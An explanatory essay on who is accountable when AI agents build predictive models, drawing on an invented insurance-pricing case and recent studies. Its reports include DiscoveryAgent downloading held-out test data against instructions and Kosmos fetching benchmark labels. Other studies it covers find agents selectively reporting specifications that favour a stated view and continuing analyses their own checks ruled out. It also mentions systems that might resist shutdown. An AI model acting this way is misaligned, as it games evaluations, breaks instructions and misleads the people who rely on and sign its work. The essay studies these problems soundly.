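# Accountability and Human Sign-off When Autonomous Agents Build Models

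## What does an agent decide when it builds a model?

Insurers, banks and scientists use statistical models to estimate from data how often a driver will claim, how likely a borrower is to default, or what kind of star a telescope has recorded. Until recently, a person built each model and could explain its design afterwards. Software now does a growing share of this work. According to *Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026), a preprint on actuarial work that has not been peer reviewed, insurers went between 2024 and 2026 from using language models to draft emails to using them for technical analyses, including pricing, with little human involvement in the intermediate steps.

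An agent is software built on a language model that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps, runs tools and code, and returns a finished product. That product may itself be a model, a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate. This model is separate from the language model inside the agent. The model that sets a driver's insurance premium, for example, may be a short formula that involves no language.

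The usual safeguard is sign-off. A named professional, the signer, formally states that other people may rely on the work, and faces personal consequences if that statement proves unwarranted. Sign-off is meant to secure accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear consequences for it. The signature's value depends on how many of the decisions the signer knows about, so it helps to count the decisions in a build.

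### A motor insurer's model, step by step

In this invented example, a motor insurer asks an agent for a model of claim frequency, the number of claims a policy produces per year of cover. The agent tests 40 candidate features (input variables such as the driver's age) and fits 100 specifications, each a complete set of choices about sample, features, model type and settings. It keeps 12 features, including one it derived from the driver's postcode, drops 3% of the records as outliers, and sorts drivers into five rating classes that determine what they pay. It logs 60 judgement points, which are steps where more than one choice was defensible. The actuary who must sign the model has three hours to review them.

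The ingredients are ordinary ones. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, describe the standard approach to claim frequency as a Poisson generalised linear model (GLM), a formula for counts of events:

ln(μ) = ln(E) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here μ is the expected number of claims on a policy, E is the exposure (how much of a year the policy was in force), the x's are the features, and the β's are coefficients that the software estimates from past data. Because the formula works in logarithms, effects multiply. A coefficient of 0.69 for drivers under 21 doubles their expected claim frequency, and one of 0.26 for a powerful car adds about 30%. Estimating the β's is arithmetic once everything else is in place, so the judgement goes into the rest of the build.

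The agent first defines the *target*. The brief asks for "claim frequency" but doesn't specify whether to count claims that the insurer closed without payment or accidents that were the other driver's fault. The agent then chooses the *sample*, including which years to use and whether to include 2020, when lockdowns kept cars off the road. Next, it decides on *exclusions*. It drops 3% of records as outliers, but a policy with four claims in a year may be a typing error, or it may belong to exactly the kind of driver the insurer needs the model to price.

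The choice of *features* involves the most possibilities. There are about 5.6 billion ways to pick 12 features from 40, and the agent fitted 100 specifications, so the order in which it searched is also a choice, and probably one that no log entry records. The postcode feature could stand for population density, which is related to traffic, or for the area's past claims, which also reflect other characteristics of the people who live there, including income and ethnicity. Someone also has to specify a GLM's interactions, which are combinations of features whose joint effect differs from their separate effects. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko give the example of an 18-year-old with a high-powered vehicle in a dense urban area, whose risk the formula may understate unless the builder adds a term for the combination.

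To get around this, they also test writing out each policyholder's details as text, using a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and feeding those numbers into the same Poisson formula. On French motor data, this outperformed the ordinary GLM, especially when data were scarce. With more data, which method did better depended on the language model and how many numbers they kept. But the method also requires a judgement about how to word the text, because adding any extra field to the end of the template changed the output.

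The agent next chooses a *model type*. A GLM is transparent. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. They are harder to read than a GLM, but they find interactions by themselves if there are enough data. Each type has *settings*, such as how deep the trees may grow or how many claims a rare make of car needs before it gets its own coefficient. The agent then needs a *metric* to rank its 100 specifications. One metric might penalise errors in the predicted number of claims, while another might only measure whether the model ranks risky drivers above safe ones. The best specification on one metric may not be the best on the other.

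The agent sets the *class boundaries* late in the build, and they matter a good deal to customers. Five classes with equal numbers of drivers put different people in the more expensive classes than five classes with equal steps in predicted frequency. Last, the agent picks *which result to report*. It could report the specification with the best score, the simplest one that scores nearly as well, or an average of several. The actuary sees only one result, though different choices during the build could have given others.

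Three hours for 60 judgement points allows three minutes each, with no time left to read the code or the report. Those 60 are only the points the agent logged. When a software library fills in missing ages with the average by default, that is also a choice, but the agent may not recognise it as one.

### Cause, accountability and liability

If the postcode feature leads the insurer to charge drivers in one district more than their claims justify, people will say that someone is responsible, but they may mean different things by "responsible".

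Causal responsibility depends on what made the difference. The overcharge would not have happened if the agent had left the feature out, so the agent's choice is a cause. The insurer's decision to supply postcodes is also a cause. Legal liability is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce, such as repaying the drivers or paying a fine. The law can hold the insurer liable even if no employee made a mistake. Accountability falls on whoever must explain why the feature is in the model and take the consequences if the explanation is poor. For the invented model, that person is meant to be the actuary, who may have had no part in choosing the feature and may never owe the drivers anything.

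Accountability can rest only with people or the organisations they run. An agent can be a cause, and its ability to produce an explanation on request makes it look as if it could be accountable too. But *Who Signs the Opinion?* points out that an agent has no professional duties and no licence to lose.

### Three stages of automation

Actuaries faced these judgement points long before agents existed, but software now settles more of them. *Who Signs the Opinion?* divides this change into three waves, with approximate dates.

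From the 1980s to the 2000s, spreadsheets and specialised software took over calculation and did it faster. The actuary specified every method and assumption. In the invented case, she would have chosen the 12 features herself and let the program find the coefficients.

From about 2010, statistical learning began to determine some parts of a model that no person had individually specified. Training a boosted-tree model, for example, determines which features interact and how strongly. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software goes further by trying many settings, often across several model types from a menu, and ranking the results. A person still chooses the overall method, supplies a cleaned table, names the column to predict, picks the metric and decides what to do with the top-ranked model.

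The preprint's main example of a workflow that agents take over is reserving, the estimate of how much an insurer must set aside for claims it has yet to pay. Standard reserving methods always give the same answer from the same inputs, so the judgement lies in choosing which method to trust and how to set its assumptions. An agent now makes those choices, runs the computation, handles the outliers and writes the narrative. The same point applies to pricing.

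An agent's choices are in one respect easier to review than those in a boosted-tree model, which contains thousands of small implicit choices that nobody could usefully list. An agent makes many of its choices as explicit steps in ordinary language, which makes a log of 60 judgement points possible, though the log may not match what the code did.

*Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (Agarwal, Amini and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, shows how far agents might take over this work. Its example is a financial firm that asks for forecasts of Asian and European mutual funds. Today a data steward, a data engineer, a reliability engineer, a security officer and a data scientist would each handle part of the request. In the proposed system, people would only clarify the goal, approve actions that change the state of the system, and receive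 the result. The proposal has no working system behind it, and Agarwal and colleagues know of no earlier work on a fully autonomous version. The paper does not dwell on one benefit of the current arrangement, which is that each part of the work has a person who can be asked about it.

### A classifier that an agent built

Working examples exist for the narrower task of building a predictive model. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent of the same name and tests it on variable stars, whose brightness rises and falls. The data were about 40,000 light curves, records of brightness over time, which experts had sorted into seven classes. Without a scientist's guidance, the agent arrived at 46 features, including the logarithm of the star's period, its colour at different points of the cycle and a mathematical description of the curve's shape. It fed them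 to LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees.

The researchers scored every system by balanced accuracy, which averages the hit rates for each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. They compared DiscoveryAgent with other research agents (Kosmos and AutoDiscovery), a general coding agent, and models trained on features that experts made by hand.

| System | Model type | Features | Balanced accuracy |
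|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | LightGBM | 46 | 86.23% |
| Kosmos | LightGBM | 175 | 85.12% |
| Coding agent, run in a loop | XGBoost and LightGBM, averaged | 108 | 84.05% |
| Expert-made features | Machine-learning models | 138 | 83.56% |
| AutoDiscovery | XGBoost | 10 | 83.09% |
| Coding agent, single prompt | Random forest | 53 | 80.91% |

XGBoost is another boosted-tree program, and a random forest combines the predictions of many separate decision trees. The 2.67-point lead over the expert-made features is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0049), but the lead over Kosmos could be (p = 0.194). Another agent, AI-Scientist-v2, reached only 63.43%, so having an agent build a model does not guarantee a good one.

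The developers ran these tests on their own system. Much of the problem was also settled beforehand, since the seven classes, the data and the experimental set-up came from an existing benchmark and the researchers chose the metric. The agent mostly decided the features, model type and settings, and it did better than the experts' feature set while using a third as many features. The insurer's agent would have to decide more, with less to check its work against, because there is no expert label for a driver's true claim frequency.

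Where an agent gets its data is also a judgement point, even when the person who wrote the brief thought it was settled. In a separate task on protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded the held-out test data despite an instruction to avoid it. The team found the download, went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with tighter restrictions. They dropped Kosmos from the same comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

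Another of the paper's cases, in which an astronomer steered the agent, illustrates the late judgement points. The aim was to pick out nearby galaxies by their redshift, a stretching of their light that astronomers use to estimate distance. The agent trained 190 model configurations over 16 rounds. During development, "nearby" meant a redshift below 0.03, but the team raised the threshold to 0.05 for the final evaluation. They then reported two of the best-performing models. The better one scored 0.971 on a measure of how reliably it ranks nearby galaxies above distant ones, where 1 is perfect. Each of these steps may well be sensible, and the paper discloses them, but nobody could work them out from the score alone. In another of the team's experiments, reviewers found few of the errors planted in a paper describing the agent's work, even with access to the code.

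### How much work agents lead

There is little evidence on how common this way of working has become. One figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and concerns its own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking, among other things, how much AI research and development AI itself performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work at Anthropic as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

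"Leads" here means AL4 on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, a person describes the task in broad terms and keeps watch while the AI does most of the work. The insurer's agent and its actuary work in roughly this way. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and Anthropic reports no measured area at AL5.

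The 26% figure warrants some caution. Anthropic derived it from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. A firm that develops language models is also a very unusual workplace, so we can infer little about insurers from the figure.

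Two months later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is a different question from who leads the tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant, though it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Readers cannot check most of the grounds for these findings, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

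## How much can those decisions change the result?

An agent's unreviewed choices matter to the actuary only if other choices would have produced noticeably different premiums. Social scientists have studied the same problem by giving many teams the same dataset and question. In a well-known case, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, recount that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. They attribute such disagreements to an accumulation of reasonable decisions, not to error or lack of skill. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. The analyst makes one set of choices, and the reader never sees what results the others would have produced.

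Studies like that are rare because they take so much work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, cite one in finance that took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of labor. Their version used 150 agents, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

### Same data, same instructions

Gao and Xiao's agents each received ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and six hypotheses about how the market had changed. Each agent worked in isolation because agents in trial runs without isolation had found and copied each other's output.

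The researchers measured spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. It ran from 0.43% to 10.69% a year, depending on the hypothesis. The spread was widest for trading volume, where the choice between measuring in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variance. Agents that used dollars typically found volume growing by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrinking by 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the period. The insurer's agent faces a similar choice when it decides whether a claim closed without payment counts as a claim.

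A more obscure choice was whether to keep the sign of autocorrelation, a common measure of market efficiency that captures how far one price movement predicts the next. Agents that used its absolute value got a median trend of +1.6% a year, and agents that kept its sign got −0.6%.

Analysts usually report a standard error with an estimate to show how much it might vary by chance from sample to sample. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 0.6 to 15 times the typical standard error, depending on the hypothesis. For four of the six hypotheses it was more than three times as large, so the standard error leaves out most of the uncertainty in those results.

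Some of this spread arises because the agents measured different things. Bertran and colleagues removed this source by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets with four language models, and a separate AI auditor read each transcript. The auditor passed 3,303 analyses, about two-thirds. With one dataset, the agents tested whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Even among the analyses that passed, estimates of this relationship ranged from negative to positive.

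Agreement between agents isn't very reassuring either, because it can come from a shared habit. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, every agent running on the language model Claude Opus measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of those on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation. When the researchers repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 of them counted volume in shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell from 10.7% to 1.7% a year, even though the question was just as open. All 150 original agents also fitted the same kind of trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance study had used a method based on relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may explain part of that difference. So an insurer that reruns one vendor's agent five times and gets five similar models has learned little about how much the result depends on the choices.

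After agents received written reviews from other agents, 42% of them changed how they measured something, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. It shrank only after each agent saw the five top-rated reports, and even then the agents seem to have been copying those reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

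### Agents with an opinion

So far the agents had no stake in the answer. An insurer's agent might well pick one up from its brief, for instance if a pricing manager writes that postcode is obviously a strong predictor. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested what a stated belief does to an analysis. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree:

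- Does immigration change public support for the welfare state?
- Does coffee affect health?
- Does social media affect teenagers' mental health?
- Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index?

For each question they wrote two opposing personas, which are short instructions that give an agent a point of view. On immigration, one persona favoured much tougher laws and the other much looser ones. Both ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Twenty agents worked under each persona, for a total of 160. Every agent ran ten rounds and fitted ten specifications in each, with the earlier results in view. It then picked one of its 100 specifications to report. All the agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

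On immigration, the average effects reported by the two groups of agents differed by 0.020. For the same one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, their estimates of the change in support for welfare were two percentage points apart. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and stated their views on the question, the gap between the camps was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The pattern was the same on the other three questions.

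The agents' results also looked far more certain. Analysts usually measure this with the z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, and conventionally call a result significant when its z-statistic is more than about 2 from zero. The two groups of agents differed by 5.7 in z-statistic, compared with 0.6 for the human camps.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which breaks any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, two-fifths of the original, so it can only have come from the choices.

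The prompts in this experiment pushed the agents harder than a passing opinion in a brief would. The personas directed agents to approach the analysis from a stated perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. The instructions for every round began by directing them to recall that perspective, and also required a wide search. However, no prompt specified a particular answer, and a gap still appeared both when the researchers switched to OpenAI's agent and when they fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate.

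Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. For $17, then, somebody could commission ten analyses and keep the one they liked.

### Exploration and selection

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could trace the source of the gap. In the first round, the opposing groups got nearly identical results. The gap then widened over the ten rounds as each agent used what it had seen to decide what to try next, and the two groups moved toward different kinds of specifications. The researchers call this exploration. The gap widened again at the end through selection, because agents tended to report a specification closer to their persona's view than the average of their last round.

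In one episode, two agents with opposite personas fitted nearly the same simple regression and found nearly the same small negative effect of immigration on support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and proposed adjusting for them. Both responses were ordinary steps that would look fine in a paper. Across all the logged specifications, however, this adjustment made a positive result somewhat less likely, so the agents' choices didn't always help their side.

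The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Specifications based on the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly gave negative effects, while those based on the flow (the net number arriving) tended to give positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The insurer's agent has the same freedom to change its result. Suppose the agent reads in its brief that postcode matters, but its early specifications, which use population density, show a weak effect. It tries the area's past claims, then a shorter run of years, then a different grouping of postcodes, with a respectable reason for each change. The actuary could choose the final specification herself from the agent's 100, instead of leaving that choice to the agent, but the brief would already have biased the set.

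Most of the resulting analyses looked sound. A reviewing agent running on another company's language model passed 137 of the 160, and it passed the opposing sides at similar rates. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics review each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them. The reviewers were not especially consistent. The average individual pass rate was 69%, and the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40.

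The reviewers saw a summary of one specification, with its outcome, sample, control variables and model, which is roughly what a published paper provides. Their instructions were to check for an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and not to treat a different defensible choice as a mistake. Nothing they saw could have revealed the other 99 specifications, so these pass rates don't show that the reviewers failed. The rates also don't measure how often reviewers catch real errors. However, agents log their discarded attempts, which human researchers rarely do.

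### How hard a push it takes

Other experiments have found agents harder to sway. Bertran and colleagues gave each agent one of five prompts. One was neutral about the hypothesis, one was sceptical and one was enthusiastic. The fourth told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support, and the fifth added, in capital letters, that this was its primary objective. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed modestly between the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts, but by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical prompt and the fifth, depending on the dataset.

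The auditor excluded a little over a fifth of the runs under the three milder prompts and more than half of those under the other two. This narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it.

Miao and colleagues cite earlier studies by Bertran's team and by Asher and colleagues (*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*) as showing that explicit prompting can make agents inflate their estimates, while ordinary or directional wording has only modest effects.

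| Study | Agent analyses | What the researchers varied | Measure of spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Xiao | 150 agents, six hypotheses | The language model | Interquartile range of the estimates | 0.43% to 10.69% a year |
| Bertran and colleagues | 4,946 runs, three datasets | The prompt and the language model | Effect sizes, p-values and the share of runs that support the hypothesis | Gap in support of 34 to 66 points between the extreme prompts |
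| Miao and colleagues | 160 agents, four questions | The stated belief | Difference between the two groups' average estimates | 0.020 on immigration |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of searching. Miao's agents had to fit 100 specifications and choose one, and they were reminded of their viewpoint every round, so a slight bias had many chances to build up. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, one sentence about postcodes in the insurer's brief may do little harm by itself, but the risk grows when a manager sends the agent back to "look again" until the effect appears. A neutral brief wouldn't guarantee agreement, since Gao and Xiao's agents had no viewpoint and still disagreed.

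There is some evidence that writing the choices down makes results more consistent. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's documented specification from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference, at least in that analysis.

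### The m-value

If the actuary receives only one of many specifications, it would help her to know how unusual its result is. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value (short for multiverse value), which is the probability that a specification drawn at random from those without major methodological errors would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

The more familiar p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data: if there were no real effect, how often would chance produce a result this extreme? The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. In its standard form it counts both directions:

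m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths with a result at or below the reported one) and (share of paths with a result at or above it)

The researchers estimate how much those decisions can change the result with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They run agents with opposing and neutral personas, record every specification the agents fit, discard those that fail review, and count the results that remain. On immigration, the procedure cost about $100 and kept 4,392 of about 6,000 specifications. Of those kept, 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one.

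Suppose the model awaiting the actuary's signature has a postcode coefficient of 0.34, which raises expected claim frequency by 40% in the affected districts. The insurer samples 200 analysis paths on the same data, and six give a coefficient of 0.34 or more. If the insurer decided beforehand to test only whether the feature *raises* claim frequency, m = 6/200 = 0.03. If it left the direction open, the standard formula doubles m to 0.06.

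The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.012 in the one-directional case if the 200 paths are independent. But specifications from the same agent run are not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones. The insurer would therefore learn much less from two runs of 100 specifications, which would cost $3.36 at Miao's prices, than from 200 separate runs, which would cost $336.

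A value of 0.03 shows that the reported effect is near the edge of what the sampled analyses support, which is a good reason to ask why the agent reported this specification. It does not show that anyone selected the specification deliberately or that the effect is false. The six paths might be the only ones that correct a fault in the postcode data, in which case the other 194 are unreliable. Low values also occur by chance, because 3% of analyses picked at random will score 0.03 or less. If the values for the model's 12 features were independent, there would be about a 31% chance that at least one scored that low without any selection.

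A high value doesn't guarantee that a result is right either, because every path can share a fault. Gao and Xiao used agents to map the defensible specifications for ten published papers. For one paper, 91 of the 192 specifications (about 47%) supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to have caused it.

The m-value also depends on who builds the map. When Miao and colleagues applied it to the human teams' immigration analyses, 13.5% had values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picking. Among statistically significant results, the figure was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers read this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. That may be right, but some human results may look extreme because the agents try a narrow range of analyses. About a fifth of the human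 specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao's agents also tried a narrower range than people do. In the map's favour, a second map built with OpenAI's agent put 93% of the human analyses on the same side of the 0.05 line.

### Defensible choices and errors

Besides making choices that a competent person could defend, agents also make plain mistakes. For example, the insurer's Poisson formula assumes that the variance of the claim counts equals their mean. Suppose the agent checks this and finds that the variance is twice the mean. The standard errors should then be about 1.4 times larger, which lowers the postcode feature's z-statistic from 2.4 to 1.7, and the feature is no longer significant. Reporting 2.4 anyway would be a mistake, because the agent's own check showed that the standard errors were too small.

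*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do this. It is named after a quality-management cycle that factories use (define, measure, analyse, improve, control). The cycle has explicit statistical conditions that must hold before an analysis can go ahead. Before studying why a product varies, for example, an engineer checks that the measuring gauge contributes no more than 30% of the observed variation and can distinguish at least five levels. If the gauge fails, the later analysis is worthless, however well the agent carries it out.

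The benchmark has 97 tasks, all with generated data. Its central feature is 40 decision points that come in two matched versions. Both versions occur at the same position in the workflow, but the data support continuing in only one of them, so an agent can't score well by always continuing or always stopping. Across 13 language models, agents took the right route 92% of the time when the data supported continuing and 19% of the time when they didn't.

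In 174 cases, the agent had correctly computed the failing check before it ran the analysis that the check ruled out, so not all of these errors can be explained by ignorance of the problem.

The 19% figure, though, comes from a strict scoring rule that counts an error whenever an agent runs a forbidden calculation, even if the report then discards the result. So Peng and colleagues also had certified experts read a sample of the reports without knowing which model had produced them. The experts' judgements imply that reports acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with a margin from 31% to 61%. By this standard, the gap between the two kinds of decision shrinks from 73 percentage points to 25 in the audited sample. The 47% is still high, and it is the more relevant number for a signer, who relies on what the report concludes.

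Telling agents that they may stop helped some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 23% to 79% accuracy on the decisions where it should not have continued, but it also began to stop when it should have continued, and its accuracy on those decisions fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on the decisions where they should not have continued. In a smaller set of genetics tasks, three OpenAI models did much better at stopping, though Peng and colleagues warn that the two sets differed in too many ways to compare the rates. No such measurement exists for insurance pricing, where fewer rules have a fixed threshold.

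### What the signer can see

The actuary can find an error like the Poisson one by examining the model. She can see the failed check in the agent's output or rerun it herself. Selection leaves no such trace in the chosen specification, because the specification itself may be sound.

In Gao and Xiao's ten papers, the decisions most able to overturn the conclusion often got little or no discussion in the published text. In five of the papers, an explicit assurance about a particular choice or check did not hold up on the paper's own data. Where authors had explained an important choice, the reanalysis often supported it.

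The actuary might correctly confirm that the 12 features are sensible, the exclusions are reasonable and the checks passed. She would then know that the specification is defensible, but not whether it is typical of the defensible ones, and the 40% surcharge depends on that. In the invented case, 194 of the 200 sampled paths gave a smaller postcode effect than the one about to be used to set premiums. She could not have discovered this by reading the chosen specification, however carefully.

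## Who is responsible when software made the choice?

Suppose the actuary signs anyway, and the insurer uses the model for a year. The postcode feature raises premiums by 40% in the affected districts, but over the year drivers there claim only about 10% more often than similar drivers elsewhere. If similar drivers pay $500, these drivers should have paid $550 but paid $700. Across 5,000 drivers, the overcharge is $750,000.

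People who hear about this will ask who is to blame, who has to explain it and who has to pay the money back. These can be three different parties.

### What each party knew and controlled

The trouble began when the analyst who set the task copied the pricing manager's remark about postcode into the brief. The agent found weak effects at first and kept searching until it found a strong one. Six parties had some chance of preventing what followed.

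| Party | What it knew | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor that sells the agent | How the agent tends to behave, but nothing about this insurer's data or brief | The language model, the default settings and what the agent logs |
| The insurer, as a company | Everything in its files, though no employee had read it all | Whether to use an agent, and how much review to pay for |
| The analyst who set the task | The data and the wording of the brief | The remark about postcode, and any limits on the search |
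| The validator, who checks the model separately from its developers | The chosen specification and its test results | Whether to pass the model or send it back |
| The signing actuary | The chosen specification and 60 logged judgement points, with three hours to review them | Whether to sign |
| The accountable executive, the senior manager who answers for pricing | That the validator had passed the model and the actuary had signed it | Staffing, deadlines and the policy on agents |

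The vendor had the most influence over how the agent searches but knew the least about the drivers. Elsayed and Jones (2026) report in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* that regulators argue responsibility should lie with the company that deploys an agent, not with the vendor of the language model. But the practitioners they interviewed said deployers can struggle to keep people overseeing every agent and its decisions. That evidence is thin, since they conducted ten interviews and both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance tools.

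### Many hands

Governments had trouble assigning responsibility for decisions long before autonomous agents existed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual responses, which are to hold responsible whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole.

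Both responses look poor in the insurer's case. The executive is at the top, but she may have run a sensible process and never heard of the postcode feature. Blaming "the insurer" is more accurate, but it gives no particular employee a reason to act differently next time.

Thompson preferred personal responsibility, which depends on causal and volitional criteria. Roughly, a person is responsible for an outcome if something she did or failed to do helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The insurer's staff could offer excuses under both criteria. The analyst could say that he only passed on a remark and that the agent chose the feature. The validator and the actuary could say that they never saw the other 99 specifications. The actuary might add that she would have lost her job if she had refused to sign.

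Ignorance is a weak excuse when a person could easily have found out. The actuary could have asked how the postcode effect varied across the agent's specifications, and the answer was in the logs. But the executive who allowed three hours for the review made it less likely that anyone would ask.

On this view, the responsibility doesn't vanish, and Braham and van Hees (2009) argue for this more generally in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. They consider Thompson's problem and Philip Pettit's later claim that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. They think it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility must fall short in principle, and that such conclusions come mainly from the method people use to assign it. The invented case seems to support them. The analyst answers for a careless remark, the actuary for a question she didn't ask, and the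 executive for an unrealistic timetable. But these failings are all modest, and together they produced a $750,000 overcharge for which no individual seems fully to blame. A signature is one remedy, because it commits a named person in advance to answering for the whole.

### A choice that no person made

Thompson's officials each contributed part of a decision, but in the insurer's case no person chose the postcode feature. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines of this kind create a new problem. He wrote that a person is justly responsible for an action only if she has control over it, meaning that she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them.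 If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

A machine that learns upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. Even a proof that the lift will eventually minimise overall waiting times would not rule out a particular error along the way. If nobody had enough control over the lift, it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He did not think giving up such machines was realistic.

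The insurer's agent only partly fits this description. The vendor could not have predicted that the agent would choose this grouping of postcodes. But the lift's decision took effect at once, whereas the agent's went into a fixed formula, where the actuary could read the coefficient of 0.34 before any driver paid a premium.

Matthias considered this sort of safeguard in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the machine was meant for places that had no expert. He added that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. But an insurer can have good reason to employ both an agent and an actuary, because checking a model can take much less time than building one.

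Matthias also wrote that human supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, which may be closer to the actuary's situation. The insurer could pay for three weeks of review instead of three hours, but it would then lose much of what it saved by using the agent.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap, or that one would matter. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that people who worry about gaps need to say more about when they occur and why they would be bad.

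The sceptics are persuasive about when responsibility gaps occur. The insurer chose to let an agent select features, and using an unpredictable tool to set thousands of premiums has foreseeable risks. A driver who shuts her eyes can't predict whom she will hit, but she is still to blame for the crash. Matthias has a stronger case if everyone was careful, with a neutral brief and enough time for the actuary, and the coefficient was still too high. But an actuary who builds a model by hand with equal care can also get a coefficient wrong. Most people would call that bad luck, and it isn't obvious why an agent's involvement should make the error more troubling.

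The claim that a gap in responsibility would do no harm is harder to accept. Even if the insurer refunded the drivers and corrected the formula, somebody would still need a reason to prevent the next overcharge. A person who makes the choice usually has such a reason, but an agent doesn't.

### Why an agent cannot answer for its choices

DeBardeleben (2026) explains this difference in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. An institution can hold an employee to account because it can affect her future, and she knows this when she decides what to do. An agent has no future to protect. Engineers can retrain the language model or shut the agent down, but that is repairing a product. The agent selects the action, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences, a mismatch that DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls accountability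 asymmetry.

Better foresight would not close the gap between the two. An agent might correctly predict that a grouping of postcodes will overcharge some drivers and still select it because its instructions reward a strong result. DeBardeleben also considers whether future systems might care enough about their survival for penalties to work. He doubts that building such systems would make anyone safer, since they would have a reason to hide their defects or resist being switched off.

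The asymmetry removes a deterrent that managers rely on when they delegate to people. A junior analyst who tries five groupings of postcodes until one "works" knows that a colleague may ask about the other four, and that a false answer could end her career. Her manager can therefore leave some of her work unchecked. This threat doesn't deter an agent when it chooses a grouping, so the insurer has to restrain it in other ways, such as limiting what it may do or having someone else review the search.

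DeBardeleben presents an argument without measurements, and he grants that the pressure on people is often weak. It may be especially weak for choices like this one. On the immigration question that Miao and colleagues studied, human teams with opposing views disagreed more than the agents did, even though the researchers on those teams had reputations to lose.

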